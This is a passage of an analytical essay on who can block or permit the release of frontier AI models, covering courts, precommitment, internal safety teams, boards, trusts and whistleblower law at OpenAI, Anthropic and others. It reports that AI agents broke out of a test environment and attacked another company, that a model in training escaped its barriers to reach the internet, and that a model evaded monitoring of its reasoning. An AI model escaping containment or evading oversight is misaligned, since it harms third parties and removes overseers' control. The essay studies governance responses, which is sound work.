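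A court that followed Ely could strike down a law that let developers hide test results from legislators, or one that punished employees for telling voters about a danger. It would not have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Waldron accepts that courts may have a role when a minority is isolated and faces prejudice, but only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. He also takes seriously the worry that legislators become careless when they expect courts to correct them.

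To protect outsiders, Ely relied on virtual representation, which ties the interests of people without political power to those of people who have it. British politicians told the American colonists that Parliament represented them just as it represented Manchester, which elected no members either. Daniel Dulany of Maryland answered that oppressive taxes on Manchester would also fall on British voters, while taxes on the colonies would not and might even be popular in Britain if they promised relief to taxpayers there. The US Supreme Court later used the same insight to protect outsiders when it indicated that a state could not put a tax on goods from other states that it did not put on its own. This gave local producers a reason to keep the tax low for everyone.

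A legislature could protect foreigners in a similar way by forbidding developers to sell models abroad with weaker safeguards than it requires at home. Voters would then live with the same safeguards they chose for others. But an epidemic would still do more harm in countries with weak health systems, and a rich country's voters would have little reason to consider that extra harm.

Future generations are even harder to protect this way, because today's voters will not live to suffer some of the consequences. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. That limit is sensible because anyone who overrules a majority on behalf of people without a vote is not accountable to those people. Unlike foreigners, people not yet born can't even protest. Both sides of the release case can claim to speak for them, because they would suffer from a catastrophe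 but benefit from faster medical research. There may also be so many of them that anyone who claimed to represent them could outweigh every living voter. So their interests are a better reason to make a legislature hear evidence about the distant future than to let an unelected guardian overrule the legislature.

### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. When he begs, they overrule what he wants then in favour of what he wanted when he could think clearly. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain self-binding, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly.

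Many writers have explained constitutions as a way for a calm majority to protect itself against a later frightened or greedy one. A court that enforces the constitution acts like Ulysses's crew, who kept him tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes an early version of this idea from Spinoza, who pointed out that the ancient Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even the kings could not repeal established laws.

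The analogy is weak because the people who make a constitution are mostly not the people who later live under it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considers why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people who never consented to it. Elster (2000) came to share this doubt. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

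Suppose a developer promised, when it was well ahead of its rivals, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Its rivals have since caught up, and its managers want to drop the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Ulysses's crew should ignore him while the song distorts his judgement, but they should listen if he shouts that the ship is on fire. Similarly, if the developer had never considered that rivals might catch up, it has learned something important about whether a pause would make anyone safer. But Anthropic says it made its pledge regardless of what other developers would do, and competition is one of the main temptations that such a pledge guards against. The managers may still be right that the pledge has become harmful, but they are badly placed to judge, so someone with less to gain should decide whether circumstances have really changed.

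*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, identifies two general objections to it: that it doesn't really bind anyone, and that it binds other people. Both apply to developers. A company that can amend its own policy isn't really bound by it. The founders' promise also restricts later managers and shareholders, as well as patients who might benefit from the model. A patient who had no part in the promise has more reason to complain than an investor who read it before buying shares. Seip's remark fits a developer that lobbies for a law requiring safeguards it already has, since the law would mainly restrict its rivals. The law might still be good, because developers would no longer fear being the only one to pause.

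A promise to the public also gives other people a claim on the developer. If you promise to repay a friend, only the friend can release you. Similarly, the people a safety commitment protects could release the developer from it, but the developer's managers could not. Millions of people can't each be asked, so a legislature would have to decide for them. This argument is weaker if the developer published its policy with a warning that the policy might change, because it then promised less.

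### Forbidding a release and permitting one

Overruling a majority to forbid a release seems easier to justify than overruling it to permit one, because a regulator can later lift a block, but a release could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Waiting is valuable if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month, but there is a 5% chance that its safeguards have a fault that would lead to 10,000 deaths, so releasing it now would cause 500 expected deaths. If further tests were certain to find any fault, and engineers could fix it at once, waiting would save lives on average as long as the tests took less than five months. Waiting would lead to more deaths on average if the tests took longer or could reveal nothing.

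Deaths caused by delay are irreversible too. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States. But in 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for experimental drugs. Economic losses from delay are usually less serious than deaths because a government can later compensate workers for lost wages.

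Consent may distinguish the patient who dies waiting from the stranger who dies in an epidemic. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to rescue five people who finds someone trapped on the road ahead. The driver may not run that person over, even to save the five. Similarly, a developer may not save patients by killing strangers who never agreed to the risk. But the release would only create a risk of death, and we let ambulances speed even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from letting ambulances speed because they may need one themselves someday. People who would face the epidemic but could never afford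 the new medicines get no such advantage from the release.

This argument applies less well to a regulator than to a developer. Blocking a willing developer stops someone else from helping patients, which needs a stronger justification than failing to help them by holding back one's own model. Similarly, stopping an ambulance needs a better reason than declining to drive one. Danger to other people can justify blocking the developer, but only if the regulator has evidence of that danger.

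Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, applies a similar asymmetry to Waldron's dispute about courts. He argues that if protecting rights too little is usually worse than protecting them too much, it can make sense to give both the legislature and the courts a veto, even if judges are no better than legislators at identifying rights. A second veto will stop some violations that the first missed, though it will also block some harmless laws. This argument supports a second veto over AI releases if the only important rights at stake are those of the people in danger, but it is weaker if patients also have a right to the treatment.

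The asymmetry can disappear when holding back a model is itself dangerous. Suppose the model can find and repair flaws in hospital software, and criminals are already exploiting those flaws with a rival's model. Forbidding the release would then leave strangers exposed to attacks they never agreed to risk. A body that wanted to overrule a cautious majority would still have to show that the release would protect more people than it endangered, and that releasing the model only to hospitals would not be enough.

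Where the asymmetry does hold, it supports a temporary block better than a permanent one. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop the House of Commons from eventually passing them. In the release case, a regulator could similarly block the sale for three months while testers attacked the safeguards, even though the legislature had permitted it. If the testers found nothing and the regulator wanted another three months, it would have to say what it still expected to learn.

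## Safety teams inside the company

A regulator can only block a release it knows about. The first people to find out that a model is dangerous usually work for the company that built it, and they may know months before anyone outside does. What they can do about it depends on the powers the company has given them.

### Advice, approval and the power to stop

If a safety team only advises, management can release a model against the team's recommendation. If management needs the team's approval, the model stays unreleased until the team gives it. A team that can stop work on its own authority can halt a training run or withdraw a model that customers already use, without waiting to be asked.

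The difference between advising on a release and having to approve it matters most when the safety team hasn't finished its tests. Suppose the team wants another month. If it only advises, the chief executive can put the model on sale tomorrow, but if she needs its approval, she has to wait, and the team doesn't have to prove that the safeguards fail. An approval rule only helps when somebody has to request approval, though. If a model broke out of its test environment, the team would need the power to end the test on its own.

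Some dangerous industries give ordinary workers the power to stop work. American rules for offshore oil rigs, which regulators tightened after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, require operators to let anyone on the rig stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A designated person in charge decides when work resumes, so one worker cannot keep a rig closed. None of the four AI developers discussed below gives its safety team a comparable power in its published framework.

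### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's safety staff advise. OpenAI sets out these steps in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025:

1. Staff run automated tests of a new model's dangerous abilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts.
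3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk.
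6. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The group settles a few questions itself, such as whether the framework covers a borderline model. Leadership can decide on releases without it, though, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule sensibly prevents the group from blocking a product by never reporting on it, but it also means the group can't insist on more time, which is often what a safety team most needs. A deadline for the group's answer would prevent endless delay without letting management go ahead before the tests are finished.

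Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore replace its members within a year.

The group depends on other staff for its evidence. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI assigned most of the research and testing to a Preparedness team, which reported to the group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team a few weeks after the attack. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.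 In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. Jain may have one, but the group would then rely heavily on one manager to notice dangers that span several subjects.

OpenAI had apparently not replaced the 2025 framework by late November. On September 28, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newer practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar safety cases.

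According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The 2025 text has the Safety Advisory Group review every release the framework covers, but OpenAI now writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, and neither wording gives the group a veto.

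### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic comes closer to requiring approval from someone responsible for safety. Its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out and interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and approves decisions to develop or release models. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to Anthropic's trust.

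A release seems to need both signatures, which would give the officer a veto. But the governance section doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a junior tester, but presumably also owns a valuable stake in the company. The experts who draft the report have only an advisory role.

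Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The bodies named in the framework include the company's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. A revision that September extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

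| Developer | Who approves a release | Power of the safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | Advice |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required approval by one officer, advice from the rest |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Required approval by a council, advice from the testers |
| Meta | A leadership team | Advice |

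### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's safety staff have no veto, yet the company held back its own work several times in 2026. On August 18, it said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Kanchwala links the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The company also tightened its monitoring, which raised the computing cost of development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

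OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework already required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the August pause looks more like keeping a commitment than overriding one. OpenAI had also written that it expected, but did not commit, to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it apparently didn't.

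The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited internet access despite the barriers around it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI later introduced Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The safety team benefits only if it is allowed to give the order.

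Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for self-improvement. thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting this, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

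The framework gave the chief executive or his delegate authority over all these decisions. OpenAI says only that "we" made them, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff demanded a pause and management gave in, or management acted first. The company deserves some credit because, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, it says it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. But its agents had just attacked another company, which gave management strong reasons of its own to stop. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the safety staff objected to a release that management badly wanted.

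### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

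NASA managers disputed the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

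Thiokol's engineers could not veto the Challenger launch, but the company nearly could, because a NASA manager had said he would not launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers controlled that advice, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that they changed it to suit an important customer. An AI company could make the same mistake if it gave its safety team a veto but let the chief executive decide the team's position.

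The engineers also faced the wrong burden of proof. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified that they had to show the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to show it was safe. In the release case, the developer promised to show that its safeguards work, so the safety team doesn't need to prove that they fail, and a chief executive who asks it to has already changed the promise. The NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. Anthropic guards against this by sending internal criticism to its board, although the board receives it only after the executives have decided.

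In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal because earlier flights with the damage had returned safely. In her view, the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, a veto would help only if the people who held it had not grown used to the danger too. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

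### Should a safety team have a veto?

The best argument for giving the safety team a binding veto is that it learns of problems first and can act fastest. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any release, so a regulator that only reviewed finished products would have been too late. A company can also end a test in seconds, while a regulator would first need time to learn what the test was.

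One accident can't show that a veto is better than advice, because managers also overrule warnings that turn out to be false alarms. For example, a company might make 1,000 release decisions, 100 of them about dangerous models. If its safety team objected to 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones, half of its objections would be false alarms.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
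|---|---|---|
| The team has a veto | 10 | 90 |
| Leaders overrule 10% of sound warnings and 50% of false alarms | 19 | 45 |
| Leaders overrule 50% of all warnings | 55 | 45 |

Leaders who are good at spotting false alarms release 45 more safe models than they could under a safety team's veto, but also nine more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is less than five times as bad as holding back a safe one. With thousands of lives at risk, it would usually be much worse than that, so even good leaders would often do better to accept the veto. The case for letting the safety team only advise is weaker still if commercial pressure makes leaders overrule sound warnings as readily as false ones.

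Giving a safety team a veto would probably change how managers behave. Those who fear a veto might hide results from the team or staff it with people who rarely object. The team would still depend on management for its pay and budget. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the claim, but a veto would achieve little in a company with such a culture.

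A safety team also has a narrow remit. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or vast economic damage. A team could follow the framework faithfully and still not object to a model that was likely to kill 200 people. The team lacks the expertise to weigh a danger against the patients a model might save, but it wouldn't need that expertise if its veto covered only whether the company had met its own commitment.

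I think a safety team should be able to block a release that breaks a commitment, but not to permit one. The people at risk never chose the team, and they can't remove it. OpenAI has said that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. By the same reasoning, a safety team's approval can't make it acceptable to expose strangers to a serious danger. The team needs less of a mandate to block such a release, because doing so only holds the company to its own promise.

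### Protecting employees who report risks

Employees who cannot veto a decision can still raise concerns with someone who has more power. In 2024, the most visible way to object at OpenAI was to resign. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then dissolved their team. It also dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Resignations alert the public but leave the company without the people most likely to notice the next problem.

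Both companies now have procedures for staff who stay and want to raise concerns. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive information. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises not to retaliate and updates its board on them every quarter. Staff can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it would struggle to hide that a public version was misleading. However, Anthropic made these promises itself and could amend them.

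California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting concerns, or use contracts to stop them from doing so, if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update.

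If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But these provisions don't cover contractors, staff whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, or disclosures to the press. Older California law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

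SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under the act, so breaking some safety promises is illegal. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. Anthropic likewise handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents. Suppose the chief executive in the release case breaks a promise that appears only in the company's voluntary policy. A tester who reports this is clearly protected if the release poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or if the company has misled the public about how it manages that risk. The tester's protection is much less certain if the only complaint is that nobody has shown the safeguards to work.

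## Boards, trustees and shareholders

Testers who believe the chief executive is about to break a safety promise can complain to the board of directors, which can overrule or dismiss her. Whether the directors would do so depends partly on who chose them and partly on what would happen to the company if they did.

### What directors may do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, the board directs the business and can dismiss the chief executive at any time, though the company may then owe severance. Directors usually leave daily decisions to managers but can take back any of them. In the release case, the board could order another month of tests, or require its approval before any model above the promised threshold goes on sale. The board acts by majority, so one alarmed director can question the release but can't stop it alone.

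Shareholders have less direct power. They elect directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, but they can't order the board to release a model or hold it back. If they dislike the board's decision, they can vote for other directors, sue, or sell their shares.

Courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made honestly, with adequate information and no personal interest in the result. They are less lenient with directors who never tried to inform themselves. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because they had no system for keeping themselves informed about food safety. An AI developer's directors could face a similar suit if they never asked to see the tests of a model's dangerous abilities, but probably not if they read the results and accepted the risk.

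The directors of an ordinary company must ultimately serve its shareholders. That duty allows them to hold back a model whose failure would ruin the business, but a delay is harder to justify if outsiders would suffer the harm while shareholders kept the profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have therefore become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* relays an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Elon Musk's high offer and fulfilling their duty to sell. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, the law could have required them to consider more than the price.

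The named benefit can be very broad. In its 2021 charter, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. In the release case, the board could lawfully side with the chief executive, who could cite the patients the model might save, or with the safety team, who could cite the epidemic it might cause.

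Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the three interests, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a pension fund with about a millionth of the shares could bring such a case. A family that lost someone to an engineered pathogen could sue on these grounds only if it also held enough shares.

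Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors, but this gives the trust much less control over a single release than over the company's general direction. Directors owe their duties to the company and its purpose, not to whoever elected them, so the trustees can't tell them how to vote. The trustees have to guess how a candidate would behave under pressure. If they guess wrong, they can replace the director, but the model may already be out by then. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also can't remove the chief executive themselves, since only the board can do that.

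### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A board that dismisses its chief executive may be unable to make the decision last. In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors in its commercial subsidiary had no vote. On November 17, the board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

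The board gave way because a company without its staff was hardly worth controlling, not because a court or shareholder vote reversed its decision. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to back down, since the same employees could have built the same models at Microsoft with no nonprofit board overseeing them.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is only an indirect test of safety overrides. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, completed in March 2024, found that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board commissioned the review after Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors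 who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, trust and safety are hard to separate, because a board needs accurate information from its chief executive to judge whether a model is safe.

The directors also gave their staff almost no reasons. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had published alarming test results and asked for a three-month delay. A delay would also have hurt them less than losing a popular leader. A board that can credibly threaten only dismissal will hesitate to use that threat over one model, so it helps if the board also has a narrower power to stop a release.

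### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in their states and OpenAI's parent was a charity. Both set conditions. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the shares. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, so the owners of the other 74% elect none of them.

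Delaware's attorney general also announced a condition that goes beyond the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot lawfully cite lost revenue as a reason to release a dangerous model, but they could still argue that releasing it would serve the mission by speeding up medical research.

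Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. This is a tightening override. In the release case, the committee could block the sale even if the safety team had approved the safeguards and the chief executive had kept every promise. It could not use this power to permit a release that the company's commitments forbid.

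Because OpenAI agreed to these terms with state officials, it can't withdraw them as easily as a developer can rewrite its own policy. The officials could go to court if it broke them, but they would first have to find out, and the company decides much of what outsiders see. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

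The same people fill many of the seats on both boards, which weakens the foundation's control. If the company's directors approved a release that the foundation ought to stop, those who sit on both boards would have to overrule their own decision, and perhaps vote to remove themselves. Aprill thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she adds that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured, so it has a financial interest of its own, even though it would spend the proceeds on charity.

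The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Because neither is a company director, they can judge a release without having already approved it. They can make sure the other foundation directors hear an objection, but they need more votes to remove anyone from the company's board.

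### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its prospectus, filed on October 26, divides the votes among five classes of shares. NDTV Profit and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describe these classes.

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | The seven founders, through one jointly held share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
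| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders decide by majority among themselves how to cast their 50.1%, so any four of them can win a general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if they can't form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' percentage.

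The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relays a report that Amodei owned about 2% of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists nearly equal holdings for all seven founders, so together they would own roughly 14%, and any four would own about 8%. Four founders could defeat a proposal asking Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause, even if every other shareholder voted for it.

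Anthropic justifies this control as protection from investors who might put profit before safety. It told investors in the prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Those who bought shares after reading this have little reason to complain if the company holds back a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status alone could lead some investors to value the shares less.

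But shareholders sometimes want more caution than managers do. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The activists could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, because he controls most of the votes. At Anthropic too, founder control protects safety only as long as the founders want it more than the shareholders do. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. At the expected valuation, a founder with a 2% stake who gave away 80% of it would still keep $6 billion.

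### The trust's majority on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Stokel-Walker writes that it can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three. Head Topics, which used AI to help compile its account from CTV News, reports instead that the trust elects three directors alone and nominates a seventh, who could break a tie. But this director can't join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

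That committee's makeup makes this account more plausible. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that a nominating committee must be independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is a founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. So the trust's nominal majority helps a founder influence who fills the seat that majority depends on.

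The trust had not filled all its seats before the share offering either. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. The seventh seat, which belonged to the trust, had been empty since a director resigned in May, so the trust had gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to. If the board split evenly over a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have cast the deciding vote on his own decision, unless he had a conflict of interest.

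Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release that the chief executive favoured. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they would have to work through the board:

1. They learn of the danger from Anthropic's briefings or from an employee.
2. They ask the directors they elected to put the release to a vote.
3. If those directors refuse, the trustees remove and replace them, though for the seventh seat they may need the nominating committee's consent.
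4. The new majority orders the chief executive to wait, and dismisses him if he refuses.

This could work against a release planned for next year but would probably be too slow for one planned for tomorrow. Requiring board approval before each major release would shorten the process, because directors the trustees had already chosen could vote on it. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could require such approval for models above a certain capability level, with relatively little downside. The prospectus apparently contains no such rule. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave these decisions to the board.

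### Who can change the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust also wanted a check on the trustees. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act as that check, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The critic later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter gave the voting thresholds for changing the trust, but all the objections still stood in some form.

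Anthropic has since rewritten its charter, and on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those who pledge the most therefore have more influence, but they still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they chose.

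In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote that could produce the same result without anyone resigning. If the trustees replaced several directors to stop a release, the founders would need the employees' support to strip the trust of its power. Employees who shared the trustees' fears could withhold that support. But OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive, and Anthropic's staff would also have to choose between leaders they know and trustees most of them have probably never met.

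The founders' special share and the employees' votes will eventually expire. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but expects the most important decisions about AI to be made well before then.

### When the trustees must approve a risk decision

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees vote directly on a decision to go ahead only when a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in that decision. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report, so either can block the decision, and the trust can do so without replacing any directors.

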